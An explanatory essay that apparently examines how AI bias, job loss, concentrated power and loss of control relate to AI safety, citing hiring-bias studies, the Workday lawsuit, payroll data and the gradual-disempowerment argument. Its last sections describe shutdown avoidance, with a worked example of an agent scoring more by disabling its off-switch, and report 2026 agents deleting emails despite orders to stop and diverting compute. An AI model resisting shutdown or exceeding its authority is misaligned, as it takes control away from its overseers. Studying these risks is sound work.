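Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, changed the race or gender that résumés suggested and had models summarize and rank them. The summaries differed in meaningful ways more often when race changed than when gender did, and the rankings were highly sensitive to both. But the rankings could move about as much after changes unrelated to demographics, so part of what looks like prejudice may be general instability. An applicant who is ranked lower because of her name has the same grievance either way, but if instability is the cause, an engineer might be able to help her just by making the model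 more stable.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether a simple instruction not to discriminate prevents bias in hiring decisions, as earlier studies had suggested. They made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models then showed bias despite being told not to discriminate, with interview rates differing by up to 12% between groups. This happened in commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and in models whose weights anyone can download.

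A gap of that size could matter legally. Kusner and Loftus describe a rule of thumb used by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Under this rule, no group's acceptance rate should be less than 80% of the highest group's. If a model invited 50% of one group to interview and 38% of another, the ratio would be 76%, below the threshold.

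The models in this study favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men, the opposite of what many critics of hiring software expect. They could also infer race from subtle cues such as the applicant's college, and their written reasoning gave no sign of it. Safety researchers who hope to catch a misbehaving model by reading its reasoning face the same difficulty.

Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the models' internal processing. A neural network turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers used a simple set of artificial examples to find directions in these activations that correlate with race and gender. While the models read applications, the researchers reset the activations along those directions to a neutral value, which left later calculations with much less information about race and gender. The differences in interview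 rates typically fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%, and the models did their other work nearly as well as before.

This is good evidence that one tool can be useful in both fields, since safety researchers study the same kind of editing as a way to detect or suppress deception. But an employer who rents a commercial model over the internet normally can't edit its activations and has to rely on the developer to do it. The researchers also had to know in advance which traits to look for, and removing race and gender doesn't help an applicant whom the model scores lower because of her age. The models they tested are now more than a year old, so the 12% figure may not hold for current ones.

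### The case against Workday

Courts have had few chances to rule on hiring software, perhaps because many applicants don't know employers use it, according to experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective*. The most important American case is Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley, who is black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says employers using its tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours (Infobae, *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA*, 2026). Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

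Judge Rita Lin has dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but kept those of disparate impact, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. A practice has a disparate impact if it puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Alignment concerns intent, so Workday's tools could do exactly what the company and its customers wanted and still break the law.

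Workday also says its technology uses only job qualifications, not race, age or disability. That doesn't rule out bias, since the hospital's software didn't use race either. In June 2026 Lin allowed the plaintiffs to pursue a claim that the tools rely on "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). A gap may mean that the applicant was ill. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the tools work this way.

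The two sides are now disputing who may sue together. Lin provisionally allowed a group claim about age in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify a wider class action that could include millions of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed this and also asked her to break up the age group. By 12 November she had not ruled on either request, Infobae reports, and she plans a hearing on the class action in March 2027.

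Workday mainly argues that each customer sets up and uses the software differently. The plaintiffs say that the tools learn from past hiring and apply the same screening logic everywhere, as lawyers explain on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. If Workday is right, testing the software before sale would reveal little about what happens at a particular employer. But if the same logic applies everywhere, a single fault could affect a large part of the job market, since Workday handled almost a million applications a day in 2024.

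### Whose preferences should a model follow?

Chatbots raise a further problem because people disagree about what a fair answer would be. Developers who train a model on human feedback usually reduce the raters' judgments to one score. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer a cautious answer to a question about abortion and 40 prefer a frank one. Training normally pushes the model towards the cautious answer almost every time, rather than 60% of the time.

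In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, Johnson (2026) criticises the "win rate" that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the new model's answer, and it doesn't show which raters disagreed or why. Johnson instead compares the range of a model's answers with the range of answers that people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey. On the question of whether they would object to having homosexuals as neighbours, the answers from Google's PaLM were closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of respondents in the Netherlands.

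Probably no one at Google intended that. But PaLM's answers also depended on whether it was asked how important or how unimportant religion is, so it may not have had consistent views to compare with anyone's. And showing that a model resembles one country more than another doesn't establish which it ought to resemble, since even a model that matched public opinion perfectly would reproduce the public's prejudices.

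Google had the opposite problem in February 2024. Its Gemini chatbot produced pictures of black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, and of American founding fathers who were not white. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people while it worked on a fix. It said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

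Part of this was ordinary misspecification. A wide range of faces is a reasonable proxy for fairness when someone asks for a picture of a doctor, but not of a German soldier in 1943. Google didn't want those pictures either, so better engineering could prevent them, but it can't determine what the doctors should look like. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research which found that image searches for chief executives produced fewer pictures of women. Some people will call that bias and others an accurate picture of who runs companies, and Gemini's designers had to side with one view.

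Donald Trump referred to the Gemini pictures in an executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that threatens reliable AI. It doesn't restrict sales to other customers, and it lets suppliers meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's instructions and specifications.

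A government has good reason not to buy software with a hidden political slant, and disclosure is a sensible remedy whichever party is in power. Neutrality is harder to require, because the parties disagree about what it is. Trump also issued an order in 2025 against the use of disparate impact. A lawyer on Duane Morris' programme says the order applies at least to the federal employment commission, while private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still rely on disparate impact. Under the order's approach, bias means treating people differently because of their race, so software that ignores race but still underrates black patients would probably count as neutral. Mobley's lawyers think the law should forbid such results.

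The two sides agree that a model is biased if it treats matched applications differently because of the applicant's race, including when it favours black applicants, as happened in Karvonen and Marks' tests. Engineers can work on at least this kind of bias without first settling a political argument.

### Would solving alignment solve bias?

An optimist might argue that a properly aligned system would have handled most of these cases correctly. If told to find the patients who needed help, it would have flagged cost as a poor measure of need and requested better data. It would have inferred that the Gemini user wanted a historical picture. This argument is plausible and applies to many cases, since many developers don't want their products to discriminate and are embarrassed when they do.

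But alignment doesn't help people whom the designer is content to harm. If an employer wants to hire only people who resemble his current staff, an aligned system will find them more efficiently than a less aligned one. This is misuse on a smaller scale than Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung had in mind.

Even if alignment is defined as serving everybody's interests fairly, so that solving it would also solve bias, someone would still have to decide what counts as fair. They would have to choose between equal precision and equal false-positive rates, or between the 60 raters and the 40, before a developer could train a system to respect the choice.

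### Is work on bias irrelevant to advanced systems?

There is a serious argument for the opposite claim, that research on bias has nothing to offer people worried about much more capable AI. Bias audits detect statistical patterns across thousands of routine decisions, but the systems that safety researchers fear most might behave well in all of those and then do something catastrophic once. Future models may also understand their designers' wishes well enough that confusing cost with need is no longer a concern.

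The last point is the weakest, because a model can correctly represent what its designer meant and still learn to do whatever training rewarded. The hospital study is valuable because it records a real failure in a widely used product, with a known cause and a tested remedy. Safety researchers have often had to rely on hypothetical robots and small experiments for examples of such failures.

Research on bias also shows that tests can mislead. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against discrimination that had worked in simple tests failed in more realistic ones. Laboratories that test models for dangerous behaviour in artificial settings should likewise expect some of their results not to hold in realistic ones.

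Not all the methods for detecting bias will work for detecting deception. Leading language models can often recognise an audit, which the hospital's software couldn't do. Karvonen and Marks could find the direction for race because it is easy to write a thousand applications that differ only in the applicant's race. To find a direction for deception, researchers need reliable examples of a model deceiving someone, and they will recognise few of these if the model deceives well.

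## Is job loss a safety problem?

Job loss is not a safety failure in the technical sense. Bias is a flaw that many developers would like to correct, but software that replaces workers is usually doing what the company bought it to do. Some safety researchers argue that widespread job loss could still lead to a safety failure, because people whose work nobody needs may lose their influence over companies and governments. So far the measured effect on employment is modest, and economists disagree about how much of it AI has caused.

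### Why machines have not ended work so far

AI takes over tasks, and most jobs consist of many tasks. An agency might have ten translators who each translate 100 pages a week. If they correct AI drafts instead, each can finish 200. If customers still want 1,000 pages a week, the agency needs only five translators. But if it lowers its prices and customers order 3,000 pages, it needs 15. It may also offer something new, such as rewriting the jokes in video games for each country, and hire people to do that.

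The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, feared for their livelihoods. Many hand weavers did end up poorer, but people bought more cloth as it got cheaper, and the growing economy produced jobs that nobody had foreseen. Economists have made much the same argument in response to later fears of automation, and it has largely been right for the workforce as a whole.

The reply fails if machines can do the new tasks more cheaply too. The agency would then give the extra pages and the jokes to AI, and could grow its sales tenfold without hiring anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could bring this about because it may compete with people in nearly all mental work. People with calculators still had to decide what to calculate, but AI systems increasingly do that as well as the arithmetic.

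People might still find some work if there weren't enough superior machines to do everything, but that work might not pay a living wage. If a machine does a job for $2 an hour, an employer has little reason to pay a person $20 for it. Rising wages today wouldn't prove that the danger is remote. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow while machines take over the early tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over the last ones.

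### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other businesses. The study follows a fixed set of employers from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could plausibly take over.

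They found no sign of mass job losses. Total employment at these companies grew about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment in the most exposed group of occupations grew about 4%.

Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared worse. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

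The 19% reflects companies hiring fewer beginners, not dismissing one young worker in five. The rate at which young people left or lost exposed jobs actually fell, at least as much as it did in other jobs. The drop in hiring is easy to miss in news about layoffs, and it hurts people who never appear in any company's records.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do the task for them, but did not fall in the same way where people mostly used Claude to help them do the task themselves. This pattern is the best reason to suspect AI, because other causes, such as higher interest rates, would not obviously produce it.

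But employment growth among young workers differed by about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, and adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved that gap to about 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well left a gap of 8 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The education adjustment may hide some of AI's real effect, since language models are good at what people learn from textbooks and may therefore harm the job prospects of educated workers in particular. Nobody can tell from these data whether it does. Employment trends in exposed and unexposed occupations also differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's causal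 effect.

### Is remote work the real cause?

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work explains more of the fall in junior hiring than AI does. Beginners need supervision and teaching, which are harder to give from a distance, so companies whose staff work from home have reason to prefer experienced workers. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom, so a study that looks only at AI may lead researchers to attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

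Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they tested exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, each seemed to explain the decline in junior hiring. For either one, a large difference in exposure between occupations (two standard deviations) went with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

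Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, reach a similar conclusion from unemployment figures. Among American graduates under 29, unemployment rose from an average of 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while it fell slightly among older graduates. They estimate that remote work can explain 64% of the rise among the young. One large company's records show how this might happen. After its offices reopened, it resumed hiring inexperienced people for teams that sat together but kept choosing experienced people for teams spread across locations.

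The timing is also evidence against AI as the original cause. Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before the release of ChatGPT. Few companies used AI even a year later. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* cites a Census Bureau survey in which 3.7% of firms reported using it in September 2023. Employees may have used chatbots without their firm reporting it, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys that put use among American workers at nearly half. But a company is unlikely to stop recruiting because of a tool it hasn't adopted.

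Remote work doesn't explain the whole gap, though. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted their payroll figures using Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, the gap fell only from 18 points to 15. One study looks at new hires and the other at everyone employed, so neither refutes the other. Remote work also jumped in 2020 and has stayed high since, while the payroll gap was still widening in 2026. This timing isn't decisive either, because the gap could keep widening without any further increase in remote work if companies hire too few beginners every year.

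Evidence on graduates is also mixed. EPI's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen over the last three years among young people with and without degrees. It concludes that AI is probably not the cause, since graduates are much more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. But AI can also affect workers without degrees, such as those in customer service. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that in more exposed occupations the decline was among young workers without a degree, while the number of graduates rose. Graduates' unemployment rate in these occupations still rose by 0.55 percentage points, so more graduates were finding jobs there and more were losing them.

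AI affected freelancers early, perhaps because a customer can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. In other research, demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no discernible link between AI and total employment.

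AI probably accounts for some of the fall in junior hiring, and for more of it in 2026 than in 2023, when few firms used AI. The effect so far is far smaller than some executives have forecast. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. He may know more than most people about what AI systems will soon be able to do, but he also raises money by promising those abilities. The payroll records show no loss of that size by June 2026, but they can't refute his forecast because it extends to later years.

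### An obedient system can still replace people

Suppose a company buys an AI system to do its accounts. The system is well aligned: it is honest, makes almost no mistakes and stops whenever someone tells it to. The company's accountants still lose their jobs. The company might have kept them if the system had invented figures or ignored instructions. Progress in alignment could therefore speed up job losses, because employers prefer to delegate work to software they don't have to check.

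Job loss from AI has a different cause from a technical safety failure and calls for a different remedy. A laid-off accountant may want retraining, an income, or laws on dismissal, and no change to the model's training will provide these. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes a similar view from the safety side. In its model of gradual loss of control, AI displaces workers until many people can't afford what they need to survive. Much of the remedy it proposes is outside the AI system, and involves managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

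AI systems that obey their owners could also concentrate wealth and power. If a few companies own the systems that do most of the work, money that used to go to employees will go to those companies and their shareholders. Wages are most people's main source of income, so inequality would grow even if the economy did well. The owners could gain political power too, because governments listen to companies they depend on for revenue.

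Safety researchers and critics of big technology companies both worry about concentrated power. The critics mostly fear that a small group of people will control everybody else. Kulveit and colleagues take this seriously, but they also think the owners may lose control themselves, because AI systems will do too much work too fast for anyone to supervise. The difference may not matter to someone who has lost a job, but it affects which remedies can work. Breaking up companies or taxing their owners requires courts and governments that people still run.

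### From lost jobs to lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues set out the best-known argument that job loss can end in loss of control. They start by observing that economies and governments broadly serve people's interests, though far from perfectly. They call this "alignment", a wider use of the word than in technical research, where it describes an AI system. People maintain it partly on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. But companies and governments also have to treat people tolerably because they depend on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much this dependence matters because we have never lived without it.

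The economic argument is that companies produce what people want because people have wages to spend. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Farmers and shippers supply coffee, for example, because people earn enough to buy it. If AI does the work, households will have less to spend unless they get money some other way. Companies will then produce less for them and more for whoever has money, which may mean other companies.

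Governments need people too. They depend on taxpayers, and they have built schools partly because they wanted skilled workers and capable soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers and officials who follow orders, and those people can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that collected its taxes from AI companies and used machines for policing would have less to fear from its citizens and less to gain from educating them.

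Losses in one area then make it harder to resist losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades to protect their sales. Culture also changes if people get more of their news, entertainment and companionship from AI systems. Competition discourages firms and countries from limiting their use of AI, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than its rivals, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its neighbours.

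Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have little say in what the economy does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, and humanity may eventually die out. Either could happen without any AI system rebelling or deceiving anyone. Each system may do exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say aligning individual systems is not enough. The process would also be gradual, unlike the sudden takeover many safety researchers fear.

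The payroll evidence concerns only the start of this sequence. Companies hiring fewer 23-year-olds is consistent with it, but we would also expect that if AI were a useful tool that changed some careers and left the rest alone. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The assumption matters because if progress stopped when AI could do half of all tasks, employers would still need people for the other half, and those people could go on strike.

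### The comparison with oil states

Some countries already get much of their money from something other than their people's work, such as oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. Many have grown more slowly and left more people poor than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, compares life in a state that depends on oil revenue to a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any job.

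The explanation is bargaining power. An ordinary government gets more revenue when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to build schools and roads. A ruler with an oil field needs little from the population beyond enough workers to pump and ship the oil. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI did most of the work, other governments would have similar incentives. According to the essays, the effect would probably be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and still takes some people to extract.

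But oil states differ widely. The essays cite research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which earned similar amounts per person from natural resources, slightly over $8,000 from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share wealth when they fear a revolt. *The Intelligence Curse* replies that a state with advanced AI could spot nearly all serious threats in advance and use cheap armed drones against an uprising.

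Norway did better still, putting its oil money into a public fund that is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. According to the essays, Norway succeeded because it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and few countries could copy that. The essays also cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

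This last finding is more encouraging than the essays make it sound. The United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, has been a democracy for a long time, so Norway may be a better guide to its future than Equatorial Guinea. But Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and it still needs its teachers and engineers, who pay taxes. No government has ever been able to do without nearly everybody's work, so we can use the comparison to see what might happen, but not to estimate how likely it is.

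In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share rose towards the levels that oil states get from oil, governments would be coming to depend on companies instead of workers. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of national income and the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes. A steady labour share over the next decade would count against their hypothesis, although their model allows for the share to collapse late.

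### Could votes, shares or AI advisers protect people?

People who lost their jobs could still vote. Most pensioners don't work, but their votes make politicians in many democracies careful not to offend them. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less. Politicians may rely on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones, and a state that no longer needs its citizens' cooperation can ignore their protests more safely. Kulveit and colleagues could add that pensioners live among working relatives and have a claim based on past contributions, whereas a whole population without work would have neither. These are reasons to think votes might lose influence, but the argument holds only if they lose nearly all of it. Voters could also act while most of them still have jobs and the bargaining power that comes with working.

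If everyone held shares in AI companies, the profits could replace wages and people could go on buying what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital doesn't keep people powerful when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost influence to factory owners. That is a good precedent for losing relative power, but poor evidence for destitution or extinction, because many aristocrats remained very comfortable. A more immediate problem is that most people own few shares and would have to be given more.

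Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would directly address the poverty that many objectors fear. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people dependent on the state just when it no longer depends on them. A government that pays for everyone's food can threaten to stop paying. *The Intelligence Curse* adds that competing countries may hesitate to tax AI heavily. It argues for avoiding the dependence, and a summary of the series proposes developing technology that keeps people economically relevant. That may be difficult if employers find it cheaper to do without people.

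The payments would be easier to withdraw if they were a grant that parliament voted on every year than if they came from a share that each citizen owned and a court protected. A government that no longer obeyed courts could take away either one, but it could also take away wages and savings.

AI itself might help. An AI adviser that faithfully served its user could read a 900-page bill overnight, warn her that it would weaken her rights, and negotiate for her with companies that use AI of their own. Kulveit and colleagues include such "AI delegates" among their proposals. But good advice doesn't give anyone bargaining power. An excellent lawyer helps a tenant but can't make the landlord need her as a tenant. Richer people may also be able to afford better advisers.

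Technical alignment helps with the wider problem because an AI adviser that flatters its user, or quietly favours the company that built it, would make her easier to exploit. She would need an honest adviser that works for her, and safety researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that. So alignment could be necessary for people to keep their influence, but it isn't sufficient. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody, including them, has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

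### When AI does AI research

AI companies are also trying to automate the jobs of AI researchers. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It had said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into its products and systems in May. These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to rate who led the work.

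The automation of AI research raises concerns about both jobs and safety. It shows that AI can take over difficult, well-paid work, including the work of the experts who build it. Safety researchers worry mainly about speed. If AI systems improve their successors, capabilities may grow faster than people can test them, and the people in charge may understand less of what they are approving.

Kulveit and colleagues' point about soldiers also applies to AI researchers. AI companies currently depend on researchers, who can object to a dangerous project, resign or warn the public. A company that needs few researchers has less reason to listen to them. Job loss among researchers could therefore weaken a check on unsafe AI long before most other people lost their jobs.

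But automating a large share of the work doesn't necessarily make it much faster. Suppose that a researcher spends 40% of her time writing code and AI reduces that time to zero. Her project still takes 60% as long as before, so she works about 1.7 times as fast. If she spends the rest of her time waiting for experiments to finish, better code won't speed her up much more.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI progress would keep speeding up by itself. It considers a case where the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing, so progress has to come from better algorithms, which let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Two effects then determine whether progress keeps speeding up. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and in most industries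 new ones have become harder to find. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which can help find further improvements.

Cunningham and colleagues measure each effect by how many percent one quantity rises when another rises by 1%, which economists call an elasticity. In words, their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

(effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries) + (effect of AI capability on new discoveries × effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

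Suppose, using invented numbers, that the effect of existing algorithms is 0.4, the effect of AI capability on discoveries is 0.5 and the effect of algorithms on capability is 0.8. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so progress continues but its growth rate falls. If AI becomes more useful in research and its effect on discoveries rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12, and each improvement brings the next one proportionally faster. This acceleration may not last, because a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments could bring the total down again.

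Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate with real data, measuring capability on an index that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many tests. For acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Compounded over ten points, gains of 9% would make research about 2.4 times as productive, and gains of 15% about four times.

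So the feedback was probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, and that the 9% seems to be rising. They don't rule out that the feedback will cross the threshold soon. AI progress can still be fast below the threshold, because companies keep adding computing power and staff.

Either problem could still occur without the other. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish broad capabilities, which are useful across the economy, from narrow ones that mainly help with AI research. If AI became extremely good at improving algorithms but remained mediocre at accounting, safety researchers would have an urgent problem that hardly appeared in labour statistics. AI might instead learn to do the work of most accountants without speeding up AI research much, and millions of people could then lose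 their jobs without any runaway acceleration.

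## Do people who fear losing control of AI mean what researchers mean?

Some people who fear losing control of AI do mean what researchers mean, which is that people could no longer correct or stop AI systems. A United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control in much the same way in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Others who say that AI is getting out of control may mean that software decides on their mortgages, that the world is changing too fast, or that nobody can rein in companies, all of which can happen even if AI systems do what they are told.

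### What people feel they are losing control of

Many people who fear losing control of AI are worried about control over their own lives. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026. Most had used an AI tool, and 27% used one every day. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. About half would keep AI out of those decisions altogether. The sample wasn't random, so the exact figures may be off, but far more people use AI than trust it to make these decisions alone.

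A loan applicant who wants a human being to judge her would object even to a perfectly obedient AI system. A bank could meet her objection by having a person decide on every loan, whether or not its software was aligned. The closest technical idea to her objection is passive loss of control, which comes from delegating too much to AI.

Others feel that society as a whole is slipping out of their control. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan before the November elections, as saying that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI". He said they felt that the world was spinning faster and was less and less in their control. This is one adviser's impression, but it would explain why people find it hard to tell a pollster which danger worries them.

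A technology can escape control in this sense even if every machine follows its instructions. Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, in *Is AI becoming feral?*, give the example of printing. Gutenberg wanted to replace handwritten books, and some decades later cheap pamphlets were spreading Luther's attack on the Church. The presses printed exactly what the printers had set in type. Ravetz and colleagues suggest calling a technology "feral" if it was once tame and then slipped out of control, like imported goats that strip an island of its plants.

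People may also mean that they have no control over the companies and governments behind AI, a problem that solving alignment would not necessarily fix. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom and found that 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. "Who is going to ask me?" one respondent wrote. Another expected companies to go ahead whatever individuals thought, and a third thought governments were too weak to restrain the "maniacs" who create AI.

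### Robots, films and the fear of an uprising

Cave and colleagues also showed their respondents eight short predictions about AI, four hopeful and four frightening. One was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. Of the respondents, 44% had come across this idea, 45% were concerned about it and 7% were excited. It seemed likely to come true to 30% and unlikely to 16%. The researchers labelled this prediction "Uprising", but its wording doesn't mention a revolt. Some respondents may have pictured a war against machines, and others a world in which computers peacefully run most things.

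The survey offers little evidence that these fears come from films. When 622 respondents explained in their own words what AI is, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six named the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. Films may still have influenced respondents, since people can pick up an idea from a film without naming it. However, people with less education and lower incomes were less likely to have heard of the uprising idea (39%, against 47% of the rest), even though British tabloids often illustrate news about AI with a picture of the Terminator. The survey predates ChatGPT by more than three years, and people may imagine AI differently now.

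Researchers' arguments for loss of control don't depend on an AI being self-aware or hating people. The military computer in *The Terminator*, which becomes self-aware and tries to exterminate humanity, is therefore a poor illustration of them. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is closer to what researchers have in mind, because it kills astronauts whose plan to disconnect it threatens its mission. The broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is closer still. The apprentice enchants it to fetch water and can't remember how to stop it, so it floods the house without any malice towards him.

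Cave and colleagues worry that people who imagine AI as robots will think about armed machines instead of biased algorithms. The same picture may also lead people to underestimate the risk of losing control, since an AI system with an internet connection can do damage without a body.

### The argument for loss of control

The technical argument has four premises:

1. Developers can't specify or train goals precisely, so a system may pursue something other than what they intended.
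2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, access and computing power, and harder to achieve after a shutdown.
3. A sufficiently capable system could gain those resources and avoid a shutdown.
4. The people in charge may not notice in time.

If all four are true of a system, it may act against its developers' wishes in a way they can't reverse. To cause human extinction, the system would also need enough power to deprive people of what they need to live, and a goal that gave it reason to do so.

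The landlord's agent that closed complaints without repairing boilers is an example of the first premise. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* suggests how training for success might produce a more general problem. A system might come to pursue success at its current task, the kinds of action that worked in the past, and abilities that make it more successful at everything.

The second premise is the least familiar. A thought experiment imagines an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system is not hostile to people, but they own resources it could turn into paperclips, and they might switch it off.

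Avoiding a shutdown can raise an agent's expected score, which gives it a reason to do so even if it has no fear of death. Suppose an agent gets 100 points for finishing a job and nothing otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. It averages 90 points if it leaves the switch alone and gets 100 if it disables the switch. Its developer could deduct 50 points each time he catches it disabling the switch. But if he catches only one attempt in ten, the average deduction is 5 points, so the agent still averages 95 points by disabling the switch. He has to catch more than one attempt in five for the agent to score higher by leaving the switch alone. He could instead award points for accepting a shutdown, but if he awards more than 100, the agent scores highest by provoking one.

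A language model could learn to avoid interruptions without doing this calculation, if interruptions lowered its score during training. It doesn't need to be conscious or malicious, any more than a chess program does when it takes a queen. In The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, experts describe an agent that is told to cut a company's computing costs and might do it by shutting down systems the company needs.

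The argument depends on all four premises being true. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. At 50% each, it falls to about 6%. But the premises are probably not independent. For example, a more capable system is likely to be harder to oversee, which makes the chance that all four are true higher than these figures.

### What AI agents did in 2026

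Until recently, the argument rested mostly on thought experiments and small laboratory studies. In 2026, AI agents began taking serious unauthorised actions against real organisations. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) lists three cases from the first months of the year. An agent published an attack on an engineer who had rejected its code. Another deleted a Meta safety director's emails in bulk while she repeatedly told it to stop. A third, in China, diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger's opinion piece gives each case only a sentence or two, which isn't enough to judge what caused them.

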